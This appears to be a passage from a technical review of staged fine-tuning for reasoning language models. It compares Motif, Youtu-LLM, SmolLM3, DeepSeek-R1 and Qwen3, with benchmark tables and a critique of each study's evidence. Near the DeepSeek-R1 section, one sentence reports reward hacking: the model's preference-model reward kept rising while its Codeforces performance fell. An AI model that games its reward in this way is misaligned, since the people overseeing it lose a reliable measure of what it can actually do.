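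The technical report lists Motif's LiveCodeBench v5 score as 50.03 in its comparison table with Qwen and 61.66 in its table with Google's Gemma 3. The first table labels the benchmark with the dates October 2024 to February 2025, and the second gives no dates. The second most likely covers the whole fifth release, including older problems, on which models tend to do better. Scores can therefore be compared only within the same table. Comparing Qwen's 63.5, from the first table, with Motif's 61.66 would make a gap of about 13 points look like 2.

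### Two more stages and a longer context

The reasoning version starts from the finished instruction model. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes two further SFT stages, for a total of five.

The first of these, "Reasoning Foundation", uses mostly open data in code, mathematics, science and tool use, with examples of up to 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Motif Technologies filtered this data by difficulty, length and correctness. From one large programming set, it kept only problems that some but not all of 16 recorded attempts had solved, which removed trivial and apparently impossible ones. It then kept only solutions that had passed their tests.

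The second stage, "Deep Reasoning Specialization", adds synthetic examples that target the model's weak points, including sets built around correcting failures, and raises the limit to 64,000 tokens. For this stage, Motif Technologies rewrote the reasoning traces to be closer to the model's own way of reasoning.

The context length grows from 16K to 32K to 64K, continuing a schedule that began in pretraining, where the limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. In the data of Shmidman and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics problems average about 15,500 tokens, so a 16K limit would cut off or exclude a large share of them. Long traces also tend to belong to hard problems. In *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), correct traces from a large Qwen model averaged 1,750 characters on easy arithmetic and 18,734 on GPQA Diamond. Raising the limit in steps therefore also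 raises the difficulty in steps, whether or not the developer intends it.

Motif Technologies argues that sudden jumps in length make training unstable and that gradual growth helps the model use distant parts of the text, but it shows no run that went straight to 64K. Li and colleagues measured a drop in performance after removing the longest fifth of their traces, which suggests that long examples are worth including but not that they should come last. 64K sequences also take much more memory, which is a practical argument for saving them for last. The company had to rework how it split the model across its processors to train on them at all.

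Motif Technologies makes the more general claim that changing the data mix during training works better than keeping it fixed. It says a fixed mix often leads the model to stop improving too early and risks catastrophic forgetting. The company presents this as a lesson from failed experiments but gives no scores and doesn't describe the runs. Even a comparison with a fixed mix wouldn't show which change had helped, because the two stages differ in subject matter, source of the traces and length.

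The company did the opposite in the RL that followed. Training on one skill at a time made the others worse, and optimising only for instruction following tended to damage mathematics and code. Every batch in the final RL recipe therefore mixes all three. Supervised fine-tuning and RL differ enough that both findings could be right, but the claim in favour of mixing comes with a clearer description of what went wrong.

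In the model card for the reasoning version, Motif Technologies (2025) lists scores before and after the whole extension.

| Benchmark | Instruct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.8 | 99.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.6 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.6 | 70 |
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 75.78 | 79.11 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, October 2024 to February 2025 | 50.03 | 65 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, no dates | 61.66 | 60.1 |
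| BBH, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks | 85.78 | 78.34 |

Instruction following improved by 3.3 points on IFEval, although both extra SFT stages focused on reasoning. The RL may account for the whole gain, because it used 10,000 synthetic instruction-following examples, filtered to favour ones the model usually failed. Without scores from between the last SFT stage and the RL, we can't tell whether the SFT raised IFEval, lowered it or left it unchanged, or how much it contributed to the seven-point drop on BBH.

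The scores in the two LiveCodeBench rows move in opposite directions. If the undated row covers the whole release, the model must have scored lower on the older problems while gaining 15 points on the recent ones. Otherwise, the two rows were run with different settings. Either way, one row alone would mislead a reader about how the model's programming changed.

### Whose reasoning traces to imitate

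During the SFT work, Motif Technologies compared two open teacher models, Seed-OSS-36B from ByteDance and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. It added synthetic examples from one or the other and measured the share of LiveCodeBench v5 problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.78 |
| Baseline plus Seed-OSS examples | 63.69 |
| Baseline plus gpt-oss examples | 33.92 |

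Training on the gpt-oss examples cut the student's score by about a third from its baseline. Motif Technologies suggests that gpt-oss reasons in steps of a different size and structure from the student's own, and that this left the student with two conflicting habits. It did not measure the mismatch, so this remains a hypothesis. It also doesn't report how many examples each teacher supplied, whether both answered the same prompts, or how many times it ran the test. A breakdown of the failures would have helped most, because a student that had picked up a different answer layout, or that ran out of space before finishing, would fail problems it could solve.

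Li and colleagues found the opposite preference in a much better controlled experiment. They had DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, kept only traces with correct answers, and trained four base models on each set of traces for about the same number of updates. All four models scored higher on average over five mathematics benchmarks when trained on the gpt-oss traces, with 54.6 against 49.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, 76.3 against 71.5 for Qwen2.5-32B, 62.7 against 57.4 for Qwen3-8B, and 50.5 against 29.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap remained after longer training, and after tripling the maximum answer length on the three models that allowed it.

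Li and colleagues attribute this to R1 switching between ideas more often. They had another model label each reasoning step, and 33.3% of R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss's. R1 was also more likely to follow one proposal immediately with another, without working out the first. Students trained on R1 traces learned to do the same and used up their space on abandoned ideas. When the researchers deleted a random tenth of the steps from every trace, performance fell much more for the students of gpt-oss than for those of R1, which is consistent with R1's traces containing more padding.

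By this account, gpt-oss should have been a good teacher for Motif. Part of the conflict is only apparent, because Li and colleagues compared gpt-oss with R1, while Motif Technologies compared it with Seed-OSS and with adding nothing. A teacher can be better than R1 and worse than Seed-OSS. But it is still unclear why adding gpt-oss examples left Motif's model so far below its own baseline.

The subject matter may be one reason. All of the evidence from Li and colleagues is in mathematics, where an answer is a number or a short expression. Shmidman and colleagues, who also worked only with mathematics, warn that their results may not carry over to code. *TraceForge* (2026) cites earlier work on synthetic traces that linked weaker coding results to mismatches in style and format.

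Quantity is another possibility, and two mathematics studies contradict each other on this point. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five base models on 5,000 mathematics problems answered by each of 11 teachers. Every model did worse when trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces than on R1's. Two of those models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also appear in the experiment with 500,000 problems.

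| Study | Student | Training problems | Taught by gpt-oss-120b | Taught by the other teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000, mathematics | 15.2 | 28.1 (R1) |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000, mathematics | 50.5 | 29.5 (R1) |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000, mathematics | 40.7 | 47.3 (R1) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 500,000, mathematics | 54.6 | 49.5 (R1) |
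| Shmidman and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo 12B | 242,000, mathematics | 88.8 | 88.0 (R1) |
| Griot and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | About 282,000, mostly multiple choice | 75.4 | 71.5 (Qwen3.5) |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tests differ. Shmidman and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which tends to hide differences between models. Griot and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which favours a teacher with short traces. Some of the students trained on the Qwen model's longer traces hit that limit on up to 15% of questions.

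Even so, the reversal for Llama and Qwen2.5 is notable. The obvious difference between the two studies is that the larger one used a hundred times more data, though the smaller one also seems to have kept traces with wrong answers, and the benchmarks are not identical. Perhaps a few thousand examples in an unfamiliar style are enough to disrupt a student model but too few for it to learn the style properly. If Motif's gpt-oss examples were a small part of a large mix, its test was closer to the smaller study, and the drop would be less surprising. Nobody can check this without knowing how many examples Motif added.

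A third difference, specific to staged training, is the starting checkpoint. The other experiments mostly began from base models. Motif Technologies was probably adding data to a model that had already gone through several SFT stages, since the 51.78 baseline is close to the instruction model's 50.03. Such a model has a settled way of reasoning. Shmidman and colleagues show how earlier training affects the loss on new data. NVIDIA had trained one of their two base models partly on R1 traces, and that model's loss on new R1 traces started low and hardly changed. Its loss on gpt-oss traces started much higher and fell gradually.

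That model still learned the new style without harm. It solved 83.3% of AIME 2025 problems in at least one of eight attempts with either teacher, and its answers were less than half as long after training on gpt-oss. Earlier training therefore does not always prevent a model from learning a new style, at least in mathematics and with 242,000 examples. When Motif Technologies tuned its RL settings, it also saw that the starting point matters. A configuration that improved AIME 2024 by about 18% from a pretrained checkpoint brought no gain, or a loss, when applied to the reasoning SFT model.

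Motif Technologies had no way of predicting which teacher would suit its student before training on the data. Yang and colleagues propose a cheap test that needs only the student and a sample of each teacher's traces. For every token in a trace, it takes the surprisal, which is the same negative log-probability that SFT minimises, and the rank, meaning the token's place in the student's own list of likely next tokens. The rank-surprisal ratio for a trace is

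$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})}$$

where $t_k$ is the $k$-th token, and lower is better. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 but ranks it second. Its surprisal is 2.3 and the ratio is 0.87. A token with a probability of 0.001 in 60th place has a surprisal of 6.9 and a ratio of 8.7. The first is something the student would not usually write but already considers plausible, so there is something to learn and the step is small. The second is simply foreign.

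Across the 11 teachers, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' scores after training, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal alone and 0.23 for the teacher's own test score. A sample of 200 traces per teacher worked as well as the full 5,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a ratio of 3.83, while those from five other teachers had ratios between 2.89 and 3.09. The student scored lowest after training on the gpt-oss-20b traces, at 42.7 compared with at least 47.6 for the others.

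This supports Motif's guess that gpt-oss reasons in a way that is unfamiliar to many student models. But the ratio has only been checked on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems. In the larger experiment, the training loss on gpt-oss traces stayed around 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for R1, yet the students trained on gpt-oss traces still did better. Li and colleagues attribute much of R1's low loss to routine tokens, such as simple arithmetic, which the student predicts easily and learns little from. With enough data, then, traces that initially match the student poorly may still be worth using.

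A developer who likes a teacher's answers but not its reasoning style can also keep the answers and replace the reasoning. *TraceForge* does this by pairing a strong teacher's answers with new reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. Motif similarly rewrote the traces for its last SFT stage, but it gives no score for the model trained on the original traces.

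## Youtu-LLM: reasoning first, general instructions second

Youtu-LLM is a 1.96-billion-parameter open model from Tencent, designed to run on personal devices. Its SFT reverses Motif's order, training on mathematics, code and science first and a general mix second. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue for this order in *Youtu-LLM* and cite precedents, but they never compare it with another. Better evidence on training with reasoning first comes from Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a small-scale reproduction of SmolLM3's recipe, and an NVIDIA experiment that moved reasoning data into pretraining.

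### The two stages

The stage 1 data is 40% mathematics, 30% code, 20% scientific reasoning and 10% agent tasks, in which the model calls tools, does web research or runs code over several steps. Stage 2 adds general knowledge questions, instruction following, role-play, creative writing, multi-turn dialogue and safety examples, and includes the stage 1 data again to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the percentages count samples or tokens, and they don't report the size, learning rate or number of epochs for either stage.

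In most recipes only the reasoning data has long traces, but Tencent added traces to its whole collection, including the general material. For prompts with no answer or a wrong one, a stronger model wrote both the trace and the answer. For prompts with a good answer, it wrote a trace leading to that answer. The two stages therefore differ mainly in subject. Sample lengths are probably also more even than in SmolLM3's data, so long mathematics traces should dominate a per-token loss less.

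Stage 2 appears to replay all of the stage 1 data. If the full collection had a million samples, 300,000 of them from stage 1, and each stage made one pass, the model would train on each reasoning sample twice and each of the remaining samples once. This would raise reasoning from 30% of the samples to 46%. A fair test of the order would compare this recipe with a single shuffled run that also contains each reasoning sample twice. When Dong and colleagues' replay recipe replayed everything, it did worse than a single mixed run on all three of their tests, though their data had no long traces.

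### Two modes from one dataset

A control token in the prompt switches Youtu-LLM between thinking and non-thinking mode. To teach the non-thinking mode, Tencent copied samples, deleted the reasoning trace from each copy and kept the final answer. Stage 2 mixes these copies with the originals.

The control token matters because the same prompt now has two correct continuations, one that opens a trace and one that goes straight to the answer. If nothing in the prompt distinguished them and both were equally common, the model's best option would be to give each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of at least 0.69 on the first token where they differ. With the control token, the model can learn both continuations and keep them separate.

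Deleting traces is easy, but it can leave poor training examples. In the counting problem used earlier, the whole method is in the working, so if only the answer "41" remains after deletion, the example trains the model to guess a number. Lu and colleagues suspect that better non-reasoning data would improve results. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face added traces instead of deleting them. It used 12 datasets of direct answers, and where reasoning examples were scarce, it had Qwen3-32B answer prompts from datasets of this kind with a trace.

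### The argument for reasoning first

Lu and colleagues argue that a model learns step-by-step deduction better "without the interference of varied stylistic constraints". Poems, role-play and proofs call for different kinds of writing, so training on all of them at once could produce conflicting weight updates. Dong and colleagues' results give this some support, since mixing did the most harm when two datasets covered the same task in different styles. But Hugging Face found that training SmolLM3 on thinking and non-thinking data together hardly changed most of its scores.

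The argument for isolation also assumes that what the model learned in stage 1 survives stage 2, which brings back all the competing styles alongside the reasoning data. Scores from the end of each stage would show whether it does, but Tencent published none.

The model had already trained on reasoning data before stage 1. Tencent's pretraining moved from general web text to mostly science, mathematics and code, and ended on a mix that was about 60% agent trajectories, many of them worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Lu and colleagues justify moving from general to specialised data with theories of human learning, including Jerome Bruner's spiral curriculum. They reverse that order in SFT, starting with the specialised material, and report no experiment to support the change.

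The Youtu-LLM report cites two precedents, SmolLM3 and "Yang et al., 2025". The second could refer to several entries in the bibliography, including the report on Alibaba's Qwen3, but the order of the entries suggests the one on Nanbeige4-3B, another small model. Qwen3's largest models did train on long reasoning data before non-thinking data, with a round of RL in between.

### Final scores and missing comparisons

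Tencent tested its model against others of similar size, all in thinking mode.

| Benchmark | Youtu-LLM 2B | Qwen3 1.7B | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 81.2 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 83.6 |
| MATH-500 | 93.7 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.8 | 37.1 | 34.2 | 64.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0 | 36.9 | 43.8 | 55.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 43.7 | 30.7 | 30.8 | 48.5 |

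Youtu-LLM's results are strong for a model with two billion parameters, and it follows instructions well after a recipe that began with reasoning. The order is unlikely to be the main cause, because SmolLM3 also put reasoning first and scored 21 points lower on IFEval. One difference is that Youtu-LLM went through RL after SFT and SmolLM3 did not. Tencent's RL data covered more than 100 types of instruction, and programs checked constraints such as word count and paragraph structure, which are similar to those IFEval tests.

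No experiment in the evaluation section or the appendices changes the order of the SFT stages, skips stage 1 or removes the replay. The appendices deal with pretraining data, such as how often to repeat tool-use examples and which parts of an agent trajectory to leave out of the loss. Tencent did test the agent-heavy last phase of pretraining by giving models with and without it the same post-training. The phase raised the share of real software bugs fixed on SWE-Bench Verified from 12.4% to 17.7%.

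### What SmolLM3 did before its fine-tuning

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a reasoning stage much larger than the SFT that followed. The reasoning data totaled 35 billion tokens, drawn from OpenThoughts3, a public set of 1.2 million examples, and from NVIDIA's post-training data with DeepSeek-R1 traces. Four passes over it came to about 140 billion tokens. The SFT set had 1.8 billion tokens, of which 0.8 billion (44%) were reasoning data, and four passes came to about 8 billion. The first stage therefore used more than 17 times as many training tokens as the second.

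This is a precedent for the order but only weak evidence that the order helps, because Hugging Face measured the gain against a model that had skipped the reasoning stage. Its rationale also differs from Tencent's. Hugging Face wanted SFT to start from a model that already had the core skill, so that SFT could focus on its specific topics, and does not mention protecting reasoning from competing styles. It recommends the extra stage when the base model has seen little reasoning data, and advises against it when the model already has the skill. By that criterion, Youtu-LLM had less to gain from stage 1 than SmolLM3 did.

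Other groups have also found that such a stage can be worthwhile. *PRISM*, which studied Granite, Llama and Mistral base models, found that mid-training on about 27 billion tokens raised scores by 17 to 30 points on mathematics benchmarks and 6 to 10 on coding, while preserving general performance. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* reports that models trained on the same mathematics and science through RL alone improved only a little. Because this comparison is with RL, it doesn't show whether reasoning data should come before or after general data within SFT.

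After SFT and preference training, SmolLM3 also did worse on long-context benchmarks, which test whether a model can use information from very long inputs. Hugging Face traced the loss to the reasoning stage. Preference training probably didn't repair it because its examples were no longer than 24,000 tokens. The team fixed the problem by merging the final model, with a weight of 0.9, and an earlier checkpoint that still handled long inputs well, with a weight of 0.1. The merged model recovered the base model's score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The general stage in a reasoning-first recipe therefore restores only the skills its data covers.

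### A reproduction with scores after every stage

Neither Tencent nor Hugging Face published a full set of scores from each step. Siri's *From Base to Reasoning Model*, a post from the company Pluralis, reports them for a reproduction of the SmolLM3 recipe on a single machine with eight GPUs. The post names the starting model as Llama 3.2 3B in one place and the 1B version in another, though its comments on the results suggest it was 1B. The reproduction uses Hugging Face's data and stages: about 140 billion tokens of reasoning-heavy mid-training, about 10 billion of mixed SFT, preference training, and then RL on mathematics.

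| Score, % | Base model | After mid-training | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2 | 34 | 36 | 37 | 72 |
| GSM-Plus, a harder variant | 3 | 26 | 28 | 27 | 60 |
| GPQA Diamond | 23 | 26 | 27 | 21 | 27 |
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 13 | 15 | 46 | 55–61 | 57 |

Mid-training produced nearly all of the pre-RL gain in mathematics and almost no gain in instruction following. SFT then tripled the IFEval score but left mathematics about where it was, since the two-point change on GSM8K is about the size of the random error. (Siri also gives 52 for the same IFEval result in a later comparison.) Advocates of reasoning first would hope for this pattern, in which a general second stage adds instruction following without erasing the gains from the first. But the second stage also contained reasoning data, so we can't tell from this experiment what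 would have happened without replay.

The GPQA scores are not very informative because they are all close to the 25% expected from guessing, with a standard error of about three points. Siri reads the drop from 27 to 21 as a sign that preference training damaged reasoning, but the model may have been guessing throughout. GSM8K's starting score of 2% is misleadingly low because a base model has not yet learned the chat format. Some of the 32-point gain from mid-training may come from learning to state an answer in the expected form.

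The IFEval score rose again during preference training, to 61 in non-thinking mode. Because of memory limits, Siri had cut the maximum length from about 24,000 tokens to 8,192 and dropped the longer examples, leaving a larger share of short answers with formatting constraints. The data mix and the length therefore changed together, as in Motif's later stages.

### Reasoning data in pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), an NVIDIA-led team, ran a controlled test of how early a model should be trained on reasoning data. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model trained only on a general corpus. For the other three, reasoning examples in question-and-answer form replaced 20% of that corpus. One of these three got a "long" set of 1.2 million examples, with reasoning traces averaging more than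 10,000 tokens. Another got a "varied" set of 336 billion tokens, made up of shorter examples from many subjects that averaged about 550 tokens. The third got both sets.

All four then received the same SFT on the long set. The table gives average scores for each subject, and the last column is the plain average of the four columns before it.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Mathematics | Science | Code | IFEval | Average |
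|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 35.8 | 10.5 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the SFT data | 48.1 | 40.7 | 14.6 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Long set | 50.5 | 40.0 | 24.8 | 34.1 | 37.3 |
| Varied set | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.7 | 53.7 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 50.9 |

The model pretrained on both sets scored 21 points higher than the one pretrained on neither. After RL it still led by nearly 19 points on an average of eight reasoning tests, and by 45.2 to 12.3 on AIME 2024. Doubling the SFT data closed only a small part of the gap. Akter and colleagues report a gain of 7.4 points from doubling, but their starting figure of 26.6 appears to be an average over three different SFT datasets. Compared with the same model fine-tuned once on the long set, the gain is 4.1 points.

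They conclude that SFT can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining, but the doubled run is too small a test to establish that. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, while 4.8 million SFT samples of 10,000 tokens each come to about 48 billion. Even with double SFT, the baseline model had seen less than 40% as much reasoning data as the models it was trying to match. The doubled baseline also slightly beat the long-set model on science, and most of its remaining deficit was in code. The experiment shows that a large amount of early reasoning data helps and that the benefit lasts through SFT and RL, but not whether the same number of tokens would help less if added later.

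The results support introducing reasoning data early, as Tencent's recipe does, but not giving it a stage of its own. The pretrained models learned to reason from data mixed with four times as much general text, so they didn't need a stage free of other styles. The varied set also worked much better than the long one. Some of that difference may come from repetition, because the 1.2 million long examples would have to appear about 16 times each to fill 200 billion tokens.

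The SFT comparisons are the best argument for ending with a general stage. Akter and colleagues took the model pretrained on the varied set and fine-tuned it either on that same set or on only its longest examples, with answers above 4,096 tokens. The long examples raised the mathematics average from 28.4 to 61.0 but lowered IFEval from 57.6 to 39.9. Adding a general stage afterward, as Tencent does in stage 2, is one way to repair that loss, but Akter and colleagues did not test how much of the IFEval score it would recover or how much it would lower the mathematics average.

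## DeepSeek-R1: general data brought back after reasoning training

Like Tencent, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on reasoning data before general data, with a round of RL between the two SFT stages. Tencent published no scores from between its stages, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives benchmark scores after every stage. These scores have a different meaning because, unlike in Motif's and Tencent's recipes, both SFT stages start from the same pretrained model, so the second does not continue from the first.

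### The pipeline

The common starting point is DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. DeepSeek first used it to train R1-Zero, with RL alone and no SFT. The reward checked only that the final answer was right and that the reasoning sat between the required markers. Over 10,400 training steps the AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults, in four stages:

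1. **First SFT.** DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of reasoning problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 (the company's general assistant) rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Training V3-Base on them produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. **RL on reasoning.** Dev1 practised mathematics, code, science and logic problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The result was Dev2.
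3. **Second SFT.** Dev2 wrote several answers to each of a large set of reasoning prompts, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 samples. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general work, partly from V3's own SFT data. Training V3-Base on the mixture produced Dev3.
4. **Final RL.** Dev3 trained on reasoning problems and general prompts together, and became R1.

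Both SFT stages make two to three passes over their data in batches of 128 samples, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per sample. In each stage, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The starting rate is five times the peak that the OLMo 2 models used in SFT. The second stage involves far more training than the first. One pass over its 804,745 samples takes about 6,300 updates, so the full stage takes 12,600 to 18,900. If the first stage had 10,000 samples, one pass would take about 78 updates.

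### Restarting from the base model

Dev3 inherits no weights from Dev1 or Dev2. DeepSeek trains a fresh copy of V3-Base on solutions that Dev2 generated, so whatever Dev2 gained from RL reaches Dev3 only as text. The first SFT stage works the same way, with R1-Zero as the teacher. DeepSeek names V3-Base as the starting point for the second SFT both in its account of the stage and in its list of settings, although the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes that SFT as applied to the checkpoint from the RL stage.

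So Dev3 went through only pretraining and one SFT stage on a shuffled mix. Among the four basic schedules, this is "everything mixed", and the staging happened while DeepSeek was producing the data. R1's results therefore provide little evidence on whether SFT should go from reasoning to general data or the other way round.

The second SFT restarts from V3-Base, so there is no earlier fine-tuning to overwrite and forgetting in the usual sense cannot happen between these stages. But a skill that Dev2 had will not reach Dev3 if Dev2's sampled solutions never show it, unless V3-Base can generalize to it from the other samples. Dong and colleagues could replay so few old examples because most of the skill had survived in the weights. After a restart, none of the fine-tuning survives, so the reasoning samples have to teach the whole skill.

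Restarting from the base model lets a developer avoid carrying over bad habits. DeepSeek dropped traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, and because V3-Base had never trained on them, dropping them was enough. By contrast, Motif's third stage removed examples that its model had already trained on. The method also takes little compute once a good teacher model exists. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU hours to create the SFT data, compared with 101,000 to train R1-Zero and 41,000 to train R1.

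The same 800,000 samples also work on models that DeepSeek did not pretrain. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, without any RL. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, lists scores for several of these models alongside those of the ordinary assistants from the same families.

| Starting model | Version | AIME 2024 | IFEval, prompt-level strict |
|---|---|---|---|
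| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's assistant | 6.3 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on DeepSeek's samples | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Alibaba's assistant | 15.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Trained on DeepSeek's samples | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Alibaba's assistant | 18.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Trained on DeepSeek's samples | 72.6 | 72.5 |

Skill at competition mathematics transfers very well through training on text. Instruction following is 7 to 16 points below that of the ordinary assistants, even though about a fifth of the samples are general. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta and Alibaba also gave their assistants preference training, which often raises IFEval scores, while DeepSeek stopped after SFT.

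### Scores after every stage

The table gives a selection of DeepSeek's scores. The Codeforces rating estimates how the model would rank on that contest site. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another model judges open-ended answers.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (first SFT) | Dev2 (RL on reasoning) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
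| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to January 2025 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
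| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Only two of the steps between columns, Dev1 to Dev2 and Dev3 to R1, compare the same model before and after training, which in both cases is RL. The other two compare a student model with the teacher model that generated its reasoning data, so the columns don't show a single model improving from left to right.

Dev1 scores 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval, which DeepSeek credits to the rewritten examples, and 19 points lower on AIME, which it attributes to the small number of those examples. But Dev1 started from V3-Base, which solved 15.6% of the AIME problems when R1-Zero's training began, so fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raised the score by about 43 points. DeepSeek gives no IFEval score for V3-Base, so the size of the gain in instruction following is unknown.

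The first round of RL then added 15 points on AIME, 6 on LiveCodeBench and nearly 5 on GPQA. IFEval changed by 0.3 points, or about two prompts out of 541. Every problem in this stage had a checkable answer, and the reward did not favour keeping to a word limit. Even so, a long run of training on only reasoning did no visible harm to instruction following.

Dev3 is better compared with Dev1 than with Dev2 to judge the second SFT, because Dev1 and Dev3 started from the same weights with the same settings and differ only in their data. Dev3 beats Dev1 by 6.4 points on IFEval, 19.1 on AIME and 7.1 on LiveCodeBench. The new general samples are the obvious explanation for the IFEval gain, but the second dataset is also perhaps a hundred times larger than the first, and DeepSeek reports no run without the general samples. DeepSeek attributes Dev3's lead over Dev2 on AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot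 to the general and software-engineering samples, which is plausible given how much both scores rise.

Dev3 also beats its teacher, Dev2, by four points on AIME. Filtering is one likely reason, because Dev2 averages 74% on these problems but its wrong answers were kept out of Dev3's training set. DeepSeek also used a wider range of reasoning prompts than it had for RL, which may also have helped. However, Dev3 scored half a point lower on MATH-500, and part of the AIME gain may be chance variation between training runs. A cautious conclusion is that 600,000 traces transferred essentially all of Dev2's mathematical ability to a fresh model, whereas a few thousand had transferred only part of R1-Zero's.

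The final RL raised IFEval by another 5.2 points and AlpacaEval by more than 25, but AIME and LiveCodeBench by less than two points each. DeepSeek attributes the small gains to the earlier reasoning training, which had already produced most of the improvement in math and coding. That explanation doesn't fit the Codeforces rating, which rose by 283 points, its largest gain between consecutive stages.

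This stage also produced the one clear case of general training damaging reasoning. DeepSeek trained for 1,700 steps and included the general prompts, scored by a model of human preferences, only in the last 400. Training on that score for longer led to reward hacking, where the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

Of the 11.6 points R1 gained over Dev1 on instruction following, 6.4 came from better SFT data and 5.2 from the final RL. The gain in mathematics is harder to attribute. The second SFT took V3-Base from 15.6 to 78.1 on AIME and the final RL added 1.7, so nearly all of the gain from training R1's own weights came from SFT. But that SFT trained R1 to copy solutions from a model that had learned to find them partly through RL.

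Two comparisons limit how much credit the general data deserves. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-use model built from the same base, scores 86.1 on IFEval, still about 15 prompts ahead of R1. R1 also never matched R1-Zero on GPQA, where it trails by 4.3 points, or eight or nine of the 198 questions.

### Qwen3: adding general data to the reasoning model itself

Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models in the same four steps a few months later, but its second SFT continues from the RL weights. The first SFT used long traces from an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The Qwen team kept the number of samples and training steps in this stage small to avoid limiting what RL could achieve afterwards. The RL stage used only 3,995 problems and raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps.

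The third stage, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* calls thinking mode fusion, teaches the reasoning model to answer without a trace as well. Its data comes in two parts:

- The thinking data reuses the problems from the first SFT, with new answers sampled from the RL-trained model itself, and the team kept only the ones that passed its checks. The stated purpose is to protect what that model can already do.
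- The non-thinking data covers code, mathematics, instruction following, translation, creative writing, factual questions and role-play. These samples contain an empty thinking block, and a flag in the user's message marks the mode.

The first part is an unusual form of replay because the RL-trained model wrote the samples itself. It already gives them a high probability, so their loss is low from the start and they change the weights very little. They mostly limit the changes that the non-thinking data would otherwise cause.

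The Qwen team then tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. CounterFactQA, which asks questions with false premises, and LengthCtrl, which sets a target length for creative writing, are Alibaba's own tests.

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL, thinking | After fusion SFT, thinking | After general RL, thinking | After general RL, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
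| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
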